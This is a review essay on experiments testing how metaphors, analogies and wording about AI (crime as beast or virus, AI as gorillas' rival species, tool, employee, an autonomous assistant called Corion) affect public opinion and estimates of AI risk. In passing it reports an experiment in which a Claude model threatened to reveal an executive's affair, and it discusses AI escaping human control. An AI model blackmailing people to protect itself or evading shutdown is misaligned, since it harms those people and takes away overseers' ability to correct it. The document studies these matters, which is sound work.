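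In a debate about AI, the speaker supplies the hint by saying what the gorillas stand for. Listeners may find it harder to apply the lesson later without a reminder. A manager who heard about Hawking's anthill at a conference may not think of it when deciding whether to let a software agent clear out a shared drive.

The general's story also made students think of fewer alternatives. Those who read it suggested an average of 1.17 other solutions, compared with 2.12 among students who read no story. For example, 28% of the students who read no story suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive, but only 2% of those who read it did. Having fewer ideas did little harm here because the story led to a good answer.

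A comparison can lead to a bad answer about as easily as a good one. In one experiment, students had to make their own plans for the general before they saw the tumour problem, and they could suggest more than one. Of the 22 who thought of splitting the army between several roads, nine (41%) went on to suggest rays from several directions. Twenty-four of the 45 students suggested sending small groups down a single road, one after another. Ten of these (42%) went on to suggest spreading the radiation over time, which doesn't work because the rays still affect the tumour and the healthy tissue equally. Some may not have believed in this plan, since students were free to write down ideas they might later reject.

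### If Saddam is Hitler

Before the Gulf War of 1991, Americans who wanted to fight Iraq compared Saddam Hussein to Hitler, while their opponents warned of another Vietnam. Just after the war began, Spellman and Holyoak asked students at the University of California, Los Angeles, to suppose that Saddam was Hitler and then say who or what in the Second World War matched Iraq, the United States, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and President George Bush (*If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?*, 1992).

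Students could sensibly match Bush and the United States of 1991 with figures and countries from the Second World War in two ways. They could match Bush with Churchill, who led the early resistance to Hitler, and the United States with Britain, or they could match Bush with Franklin Roosevelt and the United States with itself. Of the 42 students whose answers the researchers could use for this question, 34 gave one of these two pairs and eight mixed them. The choice also affected the other roles. Among students who matched the United States with itself, eight of the 16 who found a match for Saudi Arabia chose Britain, compared with none of seven among those who had already matched the United States with Britain.

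In a second experiment, 76 students first read one of four short histories of the Second World War. All four were accurate, but they gave different amounts of credit to Churchill, Roosevelt and their countries. The emphasis affected which leader-country pair students chose. Two of the histories were meant to make students split the pairs, by emphasising one country's leader and the other country's role in the war, but 86% of the students who read them and gave usable answers still kept the leader and country together.

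So once people accept one match, they tend to fill in the others consistently, and a speaker can influence which matches they make by choosing which true facts to mention. The experiments didn't measure whether the comparison made anyone favour the war, because students had to assume the comparison was right even if they disagreed. Not everyone fills in the roles, either. In the first experiment, 80 of the 122 students who tried the task gave answers the researchers couldn't use, about half of them because they found no match for Bush or the United States. People need to know the source quite well before they can infer much from it.

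If this also happens with the gorilla analogy, listeners who cast AI as the humans and themselves as the gorillas will fill in the rest from what they know about gorillas, such as zoos and shrinking forests. Nobody in the analogy corresponds to the engineers who design and test AI, because nobody designed humans. Listeners might leave the engineers out without deciding that they don't matter. In Boudry and Friederich's comparison with dogs, the breeder corresponds to the engineers.

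### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known experiments on metaphor and opinion are about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) had 485 students read a paragraph about rising crime in Addison, an invented city. Half read that crime was a wild beast "preying on" the city and "lurking" in its neighbourhoods, and the rest read that it was a virus "infecting" the city and "plaguing" its neighbourhoods. The crime figures were the same in both versions.

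The students then wrote down what Addison should do. Two people who didn't know which version each student had read sorted the answers into enforcement, such as more police and longer sentences, and reform, such as better schools and more jobs. Of the students who read about a beast, 74% proposed enforcement, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. Only 3% of the students named the metaphor as the most influential part of the text, while most named the statistics.

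Further experiments tested how the metaphor worked. Changing a single word, so that crime was either "a beast" or "a virus" ravaging the city, had nearly as much effect. But when people merely thought of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report without the metaphor, the two groups gave almost identical answers, so the word had an effect only when it described crime. The metaphor influenced which subject people wanted to look into, such as policing or education, when it came at the start of the report, but it had no clear effect at the end. This suggests that it shapes how people understand what they read next. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013) found that the metaphor still made a difference when people chose from a list of policies instead of thinking of their own.

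Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, found no effect of describing crime as a beast or a virus. They ran four experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States, and added a version that called crime "a problem". The first three experiments had about 250 people each and could easily have missed a small effect, so the fourth had 1,026. Readers ranked five policies, and the researchers counted how many of each person's top two were about enforcement. In the fourth experiment, the average was 1.05 for the beast version, 1.09 for the virus version and 1.10 for the problem version.

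In two of their experiments, people also ranked the policies before reading. The average rose from 1.16 to 1.44 in the Netherlands and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the United States, whether or not the version people read contained a metaphor. Reading about rising crime seems to have made them want more enforcement.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky argued in their reply, *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), that everyone had wrongly counted one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch programmes, as enforcement. People in the earlier research had rated these programmes 59 on average, on a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), but a new group in 2014 rated them 37. Thibodeau and Boroditsky therefore counted them as reform and reanalysed part of Steen and colleagues' fourth experiment together with a new experiment of their own. With this change, 34.0% of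 those who read about a beast chose enforcement first, compared with 29.6% of those who read about a virus.

Good evidence supported the new category, but the result depended on it, since the same data showed a slight effect in the opposite direction under the old category. Another new experiment is a better test. In it, 521 people chose between only two policies, more street patrols and better education. Patrols won 61.0% of the votes after the beast metaphor and 53.4% after the virus metaphor. If the metaphor made no difference, a gap that large would still appear about four times in 100.

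| Experiment | People compared | Chose enforcement after "beast" | Chose enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011: own suggestions, several metaphorical words | 455 | 74% | 56% |
| The same study: own suggestions, one word | 246 | 71% | 54% |
| The same study: subject to look into, word at the start | 178 | 40% | 22% |
| The same study: subject to look into, word at the end | 172 | 31% | 36% |
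| Steen and colleagues, 2014, fourth experiment: first choice of five policies (old categories) | 697 | 53% | 55% |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015: choice of two policies | 521 | 61% | 53% |

The metaphor probably has some effect, but a much smaller one than the first experiments suggested. In 2011 Thibodeau and Boroditsky wrote that it could change opinions by more than the existing difference between Democrats and Republicans. In their two-policy experiment of 2015, 71% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats chose patrols, a gap of 22 percentage points, while the gap between people who read the beast metaphor and those who read the virus metaphor was about eight points.

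### Many studies together

*Evaluating the Influence of Metaphor in News on Foreign-Policy Support* (Ahrens, Burgers and Zhong, 2022) reports that three meta-analyses of experiments (Sopory and Dillard, 2002; Van Stee, 2018; Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) all found that metaphors persuade people more than literal wording does, but that the effects are small and vary a lot. In Sopory and Dillard's analysis, the average correlation between metaphor and attitude change was about 0.07, roughly what we would see if a literal message persuaded 46.5% of its readers and a metaphorical one persuaded 53.5%.

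Ahrens and colleagues think part of the variation depends on how fresh a metaphor is. They wrote three versions of a newspaper opinion piece calling for United Nations troops to intervene between two invented countries. One used stock metaphors, such as a region "trapped" in war, another used fresher ones, such as "entangled", and the third was literal. In the first of three experiments, with 331 people, readers of the fresh metaphors rated the text higher on qualities such as clarity and accuracy than readers of the literal version did (5.63 against 5.28 out of 7). Their support for sending troops was barely higher (5.36 against 5.27), and readers of the stock metaphors supported it most (5.65).

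The researchers did find that people who thought better of the text tended to think better of the policy. In two more experiments, with 301 and 608 people and a shorter text, fresh metaphors worked in a different way. Readers noticed that the language was new, enjoyed the text more, and were then more favourable to the policy. So a fresh metaphor can help an argument, but readers may admire the writing in a gorilla analogy without becoming more worried about AI.

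In *The Psychology of Framing*, a review of research on how wording affects people, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) argue that people respond sensibly to different wording because it conveys different information. They therefore mostly reject the view that these effects are manipulation. Someone who calls crime a beast tells readers how dangerous they think it is, and readers who trust that person have some reason to take more notice. Similarly, an AI researcher who compares people to gorillas shows listeners that he or she is worried, which may be useful to know even if the analogy is poor.

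### A single word and a stated comparison

The crime experiments changed a few words and left readers to work out the implications. In the tumour experiments, researchers gave people a whole story and often told them to use it. Most of the AI analogies can take either form. Someone can call AI "alien" in passing, or can argue that humanity ought to prepare for AI as it would for an alien fleet.

A stated comparison may well have different effects from a single word like "alien". The comparison gives people a reason to change their minds, and it can reach people who would never have thought of the connection. It also shows them what to dispute. A listener can reply that gorillas didn't design humans, but "alien" gives them much less to dispute, and many people won't notice its influence. In the crime experiments, people who had forgotten whether the report mentioned a beast or a virus were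 influenced as much as those who remembered.

But this doesn't show that unnoticed metaphors are more powerful. Steen and colleagues mention other research in which metaphors persuaded people more when they recognised them as metaphors. Brugman and colleagues' meta-analysis separates metaphorical words from metaphorical concepts, which run through the reasoning of a whole message. It makes sense to separate them for AI too, because we can't infer from an experiment on the word "tool" how people would respond to Karnofsky's full argument for building tools instead of agents.

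### One case or several

A comparison that changes someone's judgement may make it worse. In 1981 the psychologist Thomas Gilovich gave students a description of an imaginary crisis in which a large country threatened a small neighbour. In one version, refugees fled in boxcars and officials held their briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. In the other, refugees fled in small boats and the briefing was in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the US secretary of state during much of the Vietnam War. These details had no bearing on whether the United States should intervene, but students who read the first version, which recalled the Second World War, recommended a more forceful response.

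Spellman and Holyoak explain this by saying that surface resemblances strongly influence which past case comes to mind, whereas people pay more attention to causes once they are comparing two cases. People may therefore make a careful comparison with a case that came to mind for a bad reason.

The forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong designed a procedure to deal with this problem. In their 2007 paper on "structured analogies", experts predicted how eight real conflicts had ended, including a nurses' pay dispute and a quarrel between countries over water. The experts had to list as many similar past cases as they could, rate how similar each one was to the conflict, and say which of the possible outcomes each case pointed to. An administrator then worked out the forecast from these answers, so the experts couldn't ignore their lists and go with their first impressions.

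| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Experts using unaided judgement | 32% |
| Experts using structured analogies | 46% |
| Structured analogies, from experts with two or more cases and direct experience of the closest one | 60% |

Unaided experts did little better than chance. Those who used structured analogies did better, though they were still wrong more often than right. Experts who could think of several cases and had lived through something similar did best. They may have already known more about such conflicts, so we can't credit the whole improvement to the procedure.

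A single vivid case meets none of these requirements. The gorilla analogy gives listeners one case and one outcome, chosen by a speaker who already has a conclusion in mind. To use Green and Armstrong's method, the speaker would also have to list cases in which a more capable newcomer failed to take control, such as the Italian army's defeat at Adwa, and cases in which people shaped another species to suit themselves, as with dogs, and then say how similar each case is to superhuman AI. Miller's essay on precedents has many cases, but they all end badly, so the extra cases don't help.

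The procedure would be harder to use for AI than for a pay dispute. Nobody has direct experience of anything very close to superhuman AI, and people who disagree about the danger would probably disagree about the similarity ratings too. But having to write the ratings down would at least show where they disagree.

### What to expect of the AI analogies

If AI analogies work like the metaphors in these studies, a well-explained one should help people understand a particular point, especially if the speaker says what the point is. It may also keep them from thinking of other possibilities. On average it should change opinions by a few percentage points, which is hard to measure. An experiment needs roughly 650 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as 61% versus 53%. Thibodeau and Boroditsky found that gap with 521 people in total, so they could easily have missed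 it. If an AI experiment with 100 people per group finds no effect, the analogy could still have one.

Steen and colleagues suggest that a metaphor may influence people only if they need it to understand the subject. If so, comparisons might influence views of superhuman AI more than views of crime, because most people already have a clear idea of crime but nobody has seen a superhuman AI. Sopory and Dillard, however, found metaphors most persuasive when the subject was familiar, so perhaps people need to know something about AI before a comparison with gorillas means much to them.

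A machine that turns the world into paperclips was a surprising idea in 2003, but people who hear about it now may have heard it many times before. An experiment on people who already know the story can't show how it affected its first readers.

People's existing opinions also matter, and they change. Neighbourhood watch programmes moved from one side of the scale to the other in only a few years, and views about AI could change at least as fast. Someone who has already decided that AI is dangerous, or that the danger is hype, has less reason to be moved by another comparison. Researchers can ask people for their views beforehand, as Steen and colleagues did, but those questions may influence later answers.

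Steen and colleagues' version of the crime report without a metaphor is also a useful model for experiments on analogies for AI. Without it, they might have attributed to the beast and virus metaphors a change that came simply from reading about crime. Similarly, if people worry more after reading that AI could treat them as humans treat gorillas, the same warning without the gorillas might have worried them just as much.

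## Experiments that change how AI is described

Critics often object to sentences such as "the model thinks" because they might lead people to overestimate AI or fear it for the wrong reasons. This objection assumes that such wording affects readers, which few researchers had tested until recently. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* by giving people the same articles about AI with and without human-like wording.

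### Seven pages of human-like wording

Between January and May 2026, the researchers recruited 900 people in the United States. Each person answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages from three published articles, and then answered more questions. Most read neutral explanations of either large language models or recommendation systems, which suggest films and products on sites such as Netflix and Amazon.

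The researchers edited these articles to use verbs that people mainly use for humans, so that AI "crafts" a text instead of "producing" it, and to make AI the actor instead of something people use. In one version of an article, nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while in the other, nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

After Hou and colleagues excluded people who got more than two of nine reading questions wrong, 815 remained. Of these, 718 had read the neutral articles and 97 had read openly alarming ones, which the researchers included to check that a single session could change anyone's views.

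The questions covered who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of AI, whether AI will replace human workers, how much safety testing can achieve, and whether AI is good or bad for society. Hou and colleagues analysed the answers using Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 7 for no effect means that the results are seven times as likely if the wording has no effect as if it has one. They count a factor above 3 as moderate evidence and above 10 as strong.

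| Subject | Human-like against plain wording | Before and after alarming articles |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility of the user | 6.7 for no effect | 4.8 for no change |
| Responsibility of the developer | 6.4 for no effect | 3.3 for no change |
| Responsibility of the AI | 7.3 for no effect | Inconclusive |
| Loss of human control | 7.1 for no effect | Inconclusive |
| Replacement of workers (six questions combined) | 9.2 for no effect | 7.0 for no change |
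| Value of safety testing | 8.0 for no effect | 37 for a change |
| Effect of AI on society | 8.2 for no effect | 147,324 for a change |

A Bayes factor also depends on how large an effect the researchers expect if there is one. For questions with a five-point scale, Hou and colleagues assumed that most effects would be within about half a point of zero. An effect of a twentieth of a point would look much the same as no effect, so the study does not rule out effects as small as those that psychologists have found for metaphors about crime. The evidence is also weaker for language models alone, for which the Bayes factor for loss of control was only 1.9, an inconclusive result.

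The alarming articles described catastrophic risks from AI, Geoffrey Hinton's warnings when he left Google, and an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair. After reading them, people rated AI's effect on society 0.40 points lower on the five-point scale and the value of safety testing 0.32 points lower. These articles differed from the neutral ones in their facts, arguments and tone, so we can't tell which lowered the ratings.

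The alarming articles may also have increased worry about losing control of AI more than the table suggests. To avoid repetition, the researchers used different statements before and after the reading, and the later ones were harder to agree with. An early statement was that AI can influence people's opinions, while a later one was that people may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell in every group, but by only 0.14 points among those who read the alarming articles, compared with between 0.29 and 0.75 among those who read neutral ones. However, Hou and colleagues compared the group that read the alarming articles only with its own earlier answers.

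In the same figures, the wording made little difference. The drop in agreement differed by only 0.03 points between people who read human-like wording and those who read plain wording. It was nearly 0.4 points smaller among people who had read about language models than among those who had read about recommendation systems.

### Blaming Dr. A.I.

Wording might influence blame more when it describes the accident itself. This matters because some companies have argued that they aren't legally responsible for what their AI systems tell people.

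*Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025) reports an experiment by University of South Carolina researchers in which 122 students read about a medical chatbot called Dr. A.I. Its advice put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended a dangerous home cure". In the other, the company had designed Dr. A.I., and a dangerous recommendation "was generated by" the chatbot. The students then rated how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were, on a scale up to 100.

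| Average responsibility | AI described as acting | AI described as an instrument |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 50 | 49 |
| The company | 72 | 69 |
| The patients | 43 | 42 |

Average blame was almost the same whether or not the text described Dr. A.I. as acting. The researchers found an effect only when their statistical model accounted for each student's experience with AI. In that model, students with little experience blamed Dr. A.I. more when the text described it as acting, but more experienced students did not. The researchers also concluded that this wording reduced blame on the company, although average blame on the company was slightly higher with it.

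This is weak evidence, because an effect that appears only in some people and only in one kind of analysis could easily be chance. The ratings were bunched at 0, 50 and 100, though, so the averages may hide something. Half of the students rated their own experience at 10 or less out of 100, which left few experienced students for comparison.

Hou and colleagues had far more participants and found evidence that human-like wording doesn't affect how people rank the responsibility of users, developers and AI. However, they varied the wording in background articles, then described the accidents to everyone in the same words. Both studies could be right if wording affects blame only when it describes the harmful event.

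### Tools, teammates and employees

Some companies now call their AI agents teammates or employees. These labels give the AI a different role, so they are closer to the tool comparison than a change of verb is.

In *Working With AI*, Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues asked 217 people to imagine working with an AI described as either a tool or a teammate. The descriptions failed to make participants see the AI in the intended role, so the researchers regrouped them by how they did see it. Those who saw the AI as a teammate felt their team was more united. But people who already like or trust AI may be more inclined both to see it as a teammate and to rate the team highly, so the regrouped results can't show that calling an AI a teammate makes people feel more united.

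A larger experiment tested whether managers check an AI's work less carefully when they think of it as an employee. Managers in human resources and finance reviewed identical documents that contained deliberate errors. The researchers attributed the documents to an AI tool, an AI employee or a human employee. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary paper based on a survey of 1,261 managers, reports no significant difference on average between the "AI tool" and "AI employee" labels.

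They did find a difference among the 23% of managers whose organisations already list AI agents on their organisation charts. These managers caught 16% fewer errors when they believed that an AI employee, rather than an AI tool, had written the documents. They also asked for further review more often and held the AI more responsible. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* quotes a manager whose organisation has an AI agent named Kevin. When something goes wrong, people there ask why Kevin made a mistake.

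The word "employee" may mean more to managers whose companies have given an AI a job and a place on the organization chart. But this group has fewer than 300 people, split between three descriptions. Such companies also tend to be large and to work in technology or finance, so something else about these managers could explain why the description affected them.

If the result holds up, calling AI an employee can cause practical problems. The managers still had to approve the documents, and nobody can discipline an AI for an error that a manager failed to catch.

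### An assistant that chooses its own goals

Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, changed what people believed an AI could do. In four preregistered experiments, with plans published in advance, 2,702 US adults read about Corion, a fictional assistant that does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarises information.

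Some people read about an autonomous Corion that could turn itself on at any time and acted completely independently. When a cool breeze entered the room, it turned itself on, gave up its calculations and decided to read about wind and heat instead. Others read that Corion could never turn itself on and stayed off until someone needed a calculation. The researchers also varied sentience, the ability to sense and feel. A sentient Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze, while a non-sentient one felt nothing.

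Everyone then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime. The participants rated Corion's mind and answered questions about whether AI in general may harm people, whether it deserves moral consideration, and whether governments should ban certain advanced kinds of AI.

The first experiment varied only autonomy (254 participants), the second varied only sentience (256), and the third and fourth varied both (741 and 1,451). The table gives effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. The values for the last two experiments are approximate because they were converted from the published test statistics.

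| Effect on views of AI in general | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 | Experiment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy on perceived threat | 0.28 | Not varied | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Sentience on perceived threat | Not varied | 0.32 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Autonomy on moral treatment | 0.44 | Not varied | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Sentience on moral treatment | Not varied | 0.24 (borderline) | 0.41 | 0.28 |
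| Autonomy on support for bans | No clear effect | Not varied | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Sentience on support for bans | Not varied | 0.30 | −0.15 | No clear effect |

Autonomy increased the perceived threat in all three experiments that varied it, but the effect was small. With a d of 0.28, a random person who read about the autonomous Corion would find AI more threatening than a random person from the other group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the description had no effect. With the d of 0.11 from the largest experiment, the figure would be 53%.

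Describing Corion as sentient made AI seem more threatening only in the experiment that didn't specify whether Corion was autonomous. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that people assume a machine with feelings also makes its own decisions. In that experiment, people who read about the sentient Corion did rate it as much more autonomous.

Pauketat and colleagues conclude that sentience increases moral consideration more than autonomy does. Their third experiment supports this, but in the fourth the two had similar effects on how people thought AI should be treated. Sentience did have a much larger effect than autonomy on whether Corion seemed to have a mind at all.

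Describing AI as autonomous never clearly changed support for bans. In every experiment, people who found AI more threatening tended to support bans more, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58, so we might expect a description that makes AI seem more threatening to increase support too. Perhaps the increase in perceived threat was too small, or learning about one assistant didn't seem relevant to a national or global policy. The questions also covered only bans, including one on developing AI-enhanced humans. People who want inspections or licences for autonomous AI could reasonably have opposed every ban.

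The worst thing the autonomous Corion does is abandon its calculations to read about the weather. People still became slightly more worried about AI in general, so they found independence threatening even without an example of harm or hostility.

### Pandora's box and the amplifier

Some older experiments changed the whole message. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* reports a nationally representative survey in which people read a text that presented AI either as social progress or as a Pandora's box. Those who read about social progress supported AI more. The reported difference is between the two texts, so we can't tell whether one raised support, the other lowered it, or both. Pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing film robots had no effect by themselves, but they changed the effects of the texts.

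The FrameWorks Institute, a US non-profit that studies how to communicate about social problems, tested metaphors for bias in AI. It surveyed 7,867 adults between July 2022 and March 2023, mostly before ChatGPT had become familiar. *Framing the Social Implications of AI*, published in May 2026, reports the results and recommends the metaphors that AI "echoes" the biases in its data and "amplifies" them.

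In the survey, some people read a short message and others read nothing. The amplifier message reduced agreement that AI is unbiased by about 4%. A message that AI echoes society's biases had no clear effect on agreement that biased generative AI causes harm, but a version rewritten to claim that AI echoes the interests of the powerful raised that agreement by 6.5%.

Both versions of the echo message used the same metaphor, so the added claim about power may explain why their effects differed. The design can't show that the metaphors helped, because the comparison group read nothing and so missed the plain information about bias as well as the metaphors. In an earlier round of the survey, a mostly literal message changed answers by roughly 3% to 7%. It said that AI is only as good as the data it is trained on.

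The institute also tried comparing AI to a rigged game, but only in 50 short interviews. The survey instead included a message about a "rigged system", in which the rich and powerful control AI and use it to stay in power. That message is a political argument about who benefits from AI, so its results are not a test of the game metaphor.

None of these metaphors was about superhuman AI, but one finding is relevant to it. In focus groups and interviews, FrameWorks Institute researchers told people that AI isn't aware or conscious the way humans are. Some participants who had argued that AI thinks for itself and might one day take over seemed reassured. The institute recommends the statement partly because it makes such fears less prominent and lets people focus on present harms.

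Today's AI may be unconscious, but that is a poor reason to stop worrying about a takeover. A machine with the wrong goals and enough ability could turn the world into paperclips without feeling anything. Someone who concludes that an unconscious AI can't escape human control has been misled, even if they have learned something true about how AI works.

### Why facts seem to matter more than verbs

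Hou and colleagues changed the wording and tried to keep the facts the same, whereas Pauketat and colleagues changed the facts. The simplest explanation of their results is that people respond mainly to the new information in a description. "The model thinks" adds little for someone who already knows what a chatbot does, but they may learn something about an AI's abilities from reading that it can ignore a task and choose another one.

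The fourth Corion experiment supports this explanation. The earlier experiments labelled the descriptions "autonomy" and "sentience". For the fourth, the researchers removed these labels in case they brought other ideas to mind. Describing AI as autonomous still made it seem more threatening, though less so than before, so the effect didn't depend entirely on the label.

The studies also differ in other ways. People had never heard of Corion, so they could judge it only by its description, whereas most had probably used a language model or a recommendation system. Pauketat and colleagues also compared two extremes, an assistant that acts completely independently and one that can never turn itself on. A more ordinary degree of autonomy might have had a smaller effect.

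To separate these explanations, researchers could have some people read about Corion and others about a well-known chatbot. Within each group, they would vary both the wording and whether the system can choose its own goals. If facts matter more than wording, that should be true for the chatbot as well as for Corion.

Even then, a change in opinion wouldn't show that people had become better informed. Most questions in these studies are about people's opinions on the future or on what is right, and nobody can yet check the answers. It would be more useful to ask people to predict something measurable, such as how often a current AI agent will break an explicit rule, and see which description makes their predictions more accurate.

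### Tools, species and aliens

In the plain versions of the articles, companies "use" recommendation systems to influence customers, which is how people talk about tools. Readers of these versions were no less worried about losing control than readers of the human-like ones. Describing AI as something people use is therefore unlikely to reassure many people about superhuman AI.

The full tool comparison includes a claim about what the system can do. Karnofsky's tool AI, for example, shows its plan to a person and waits. The Corion that never acts independently is closer to this, and people who read about it found AI in general slightly less threatening than people who read about the autonomous one did. A company's accurate description of a product that waits for instructions may therefore mislead customers about AI in general, by making them feel safer about other systems that don't wait.

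Comparing AI to a second species implies both autonomy and much greater ability. As far as participants knew, Corion was no cleverer than people, so the experiments show only how independence affects people's views. Independence may be part of why the species comparison is frightening. If so, a listener may accept that AI will have its own goals because the word "species" suggests it, without noticing that the gorilla comparison gives no evidence for this.

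None of these studies varied how strange an AI's mind is, which is what Harari means by "alien intelligence". Human-like wording makes AI seem more familiar, and so does describing a machine as enjoying a cool breeze. To test Harari's comparison, researchers could describe two assistants with the same abilities, one that solves problems in ways people recognise and one whose methods nobody can follow. The comparison with an approaching alien fleet is meant to persuade people to prepare early, so researchers would have to ask participants when governments should start preparing for superhuman AI. They would then compare the answers of people who read the fleet analogy with those of people who read a plain statement that superhuman AI may arrive within a few decades.

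## Tests of AI-risk arguments on lay audiences

In 2024 Katja Grace and Nathan Young tested how members of the American public responded to eleven arguments that AI could be catastrophic. They call it a "small and scrappy poll" in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, but nobody seems to have come closer to comparing the analogies directly.

### Eleven arguments, one of them about music

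The poll had four rounds and about 570 participants, 500 of them in the main round. Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity go extinct or lose most of its power. They then read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave a second estimate.

In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. Excluding one argument that served as a control, estimates rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points. That is small compared with the estimates people gave before reading anything, which had an average of 24% and a median of 11%.

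The arguments that raised estimates most were about human affairs getting out of control. One was that people who now agree about what is good might want very different futures if AI gave them much more power, so whoever got their way would ruin things for everyone else. Another, "catastrophic tools", was that AI would speed up the invention of dangerous technologies and make them available to more people. The second species argument and other arguments about AI systems with their own goals did less well.

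If that ranking is right, calling AI a tool may not reassure people much, because the catastrophic tools argument applies even if AI is only a tool. The poll tests the gorilla comparison less directly, because the second species argument in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* doesn't mention gorillas. A listener who pictures a gorilla in a zoo might react differently.

Grace and Young introduced the control, like the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. It did poorly at raising estimates, though two of the real arguments did worse.

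The argument from expert opinion, which campaigners often use, performed worst. A commenter on the poll suggested that this was because the argument gave 5% as an example of the chance that experts assign to human extinction, when many participants had started well above that. Someone who has just said 24% has good reason to lower their estimate after hearing that experts say 5%.

### How much the poll can bear

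Of the 500 people, 100 (20%) moved up and 75 (15%) moved down. If people were equally likely to move either way, a gap at least that wide would still appear about six or seven times in 100. The ranking of the arguments is much less reliable, because each argument had about 45 readers, of whom roughly nine moved up and seven moved down, so two or three people could have changed its place.

The answer format also affected people's estimates. Those who used a slider changed their estimates more often, both up and down, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice. Some of the changes in the poll must therefore come from people failing to reproduce their earlier answer. Those who chose between buttons gave much lower estimates from the start, perhaps because the buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable.

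The poll is decent evidence that one short argument doesn't change most people's estimates. It can't show that the "catastrophic tools" argument is more persuasive than the "second species" argument, let alone by how much.

In an early round, Grace and Young listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 didn't change them. Under the second species argument, for example, AI Impacts objects that powerful countries control weaker ones today without wiping them out, and that most colonised countries eventually became independent. After Grace and Young removed the counterarguments, estimates went up on average instead of down.

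A split of 21 to seven would happen by chance only about one time in 80, so it deserves attention even with 40 people. But Grace and Young didn't assign people at random to see counterarguments or not, and the rounds may have differed in other ways. If the effect is real, a speaker who persuades an audience with the gorilla comparison may lose most of the gain when somebody replies that gorillas didn't design humans. One reader of the poll proposed adding an answer to each counterargument to see whether people would swing back.

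### Four effects that people confuse

One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate of the danger from 26% to 0%. This may have been carelessness. But an argument can affect a listener in at least four ways, which don't have to go together:

- The listener finds the argument compelling.
- The listener changes their estimate of the danger.
- The listener wants something done about it.
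- The listener reasons better about the danger than before.

People can admire the gorilla comparison without changing their estimate of the risk from AI. They can also raise that estimate from, say, 10% to 30% and still want politicians to deal with rents first. A frightening story could win admiration, raise estimates and get people to sign a petition without helping anyone think more clearly about AI.

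### An hour at Harvard

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. On 11 March 2026 Soares spoke about the book at Harvard for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a physicist there, then discussed it with him for about 35 minutes and raised objections. One was that language models might understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

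*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the audience's anonymous answers before and after the event. Attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people in the hall, 89 answered both times in a way that let the researchers match their answers. The average estimate among these 89 rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

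| Familiarity with the topic before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |
| All, including one person who had heard nothing | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 |

These numbers are less precise than they look. People chose between seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and the researchers counted each answer as the midpoint of its range, so one step in the middle of the scale counts as 20 points. Nine of the 15 people who knew only a little moved up, and the group's average rise of 12 points is what we would see if each of the nine had moved one such step.

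At Harvard, 29 people raised their answers and six lowered them. Random errors should lower answers about as often as they raise them, so something about the evening almost certainly influenced people. In the AI Impacts poll, increases and decreases were nearly balanced, perhaps because an hour of discussion has more effect than a paragraph.

Politeness could also explain the change in answers. The audience answered the same questions before and after an hour with a speaker who thinks AI may kill everyone. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the pressure to be polite, which anonymous answers reduce but don't remove. Without a control group, they can't separate that pressure from the effect of the arguments. A control group could have spent the hour on a different science book and answered the same questions.

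The audience wasn't typical either. The announcement, Harvard University's *Harvard Science Book Talk* (2026), begins with the claim that the scramble for superhuman AI "has put us on the path to extinction", so people who consider this ridiculous had little reason to come. Before Soares spoke, the median answer was already in the 40–60% range. AI researchers had given a median of 5% to a similar question in 2023, though that question didn't assume that nobody would impede the companies. Hardly anyone in the sample was new to the subject, and 73 of the 89 said they had heard at least a moderate amount about it.

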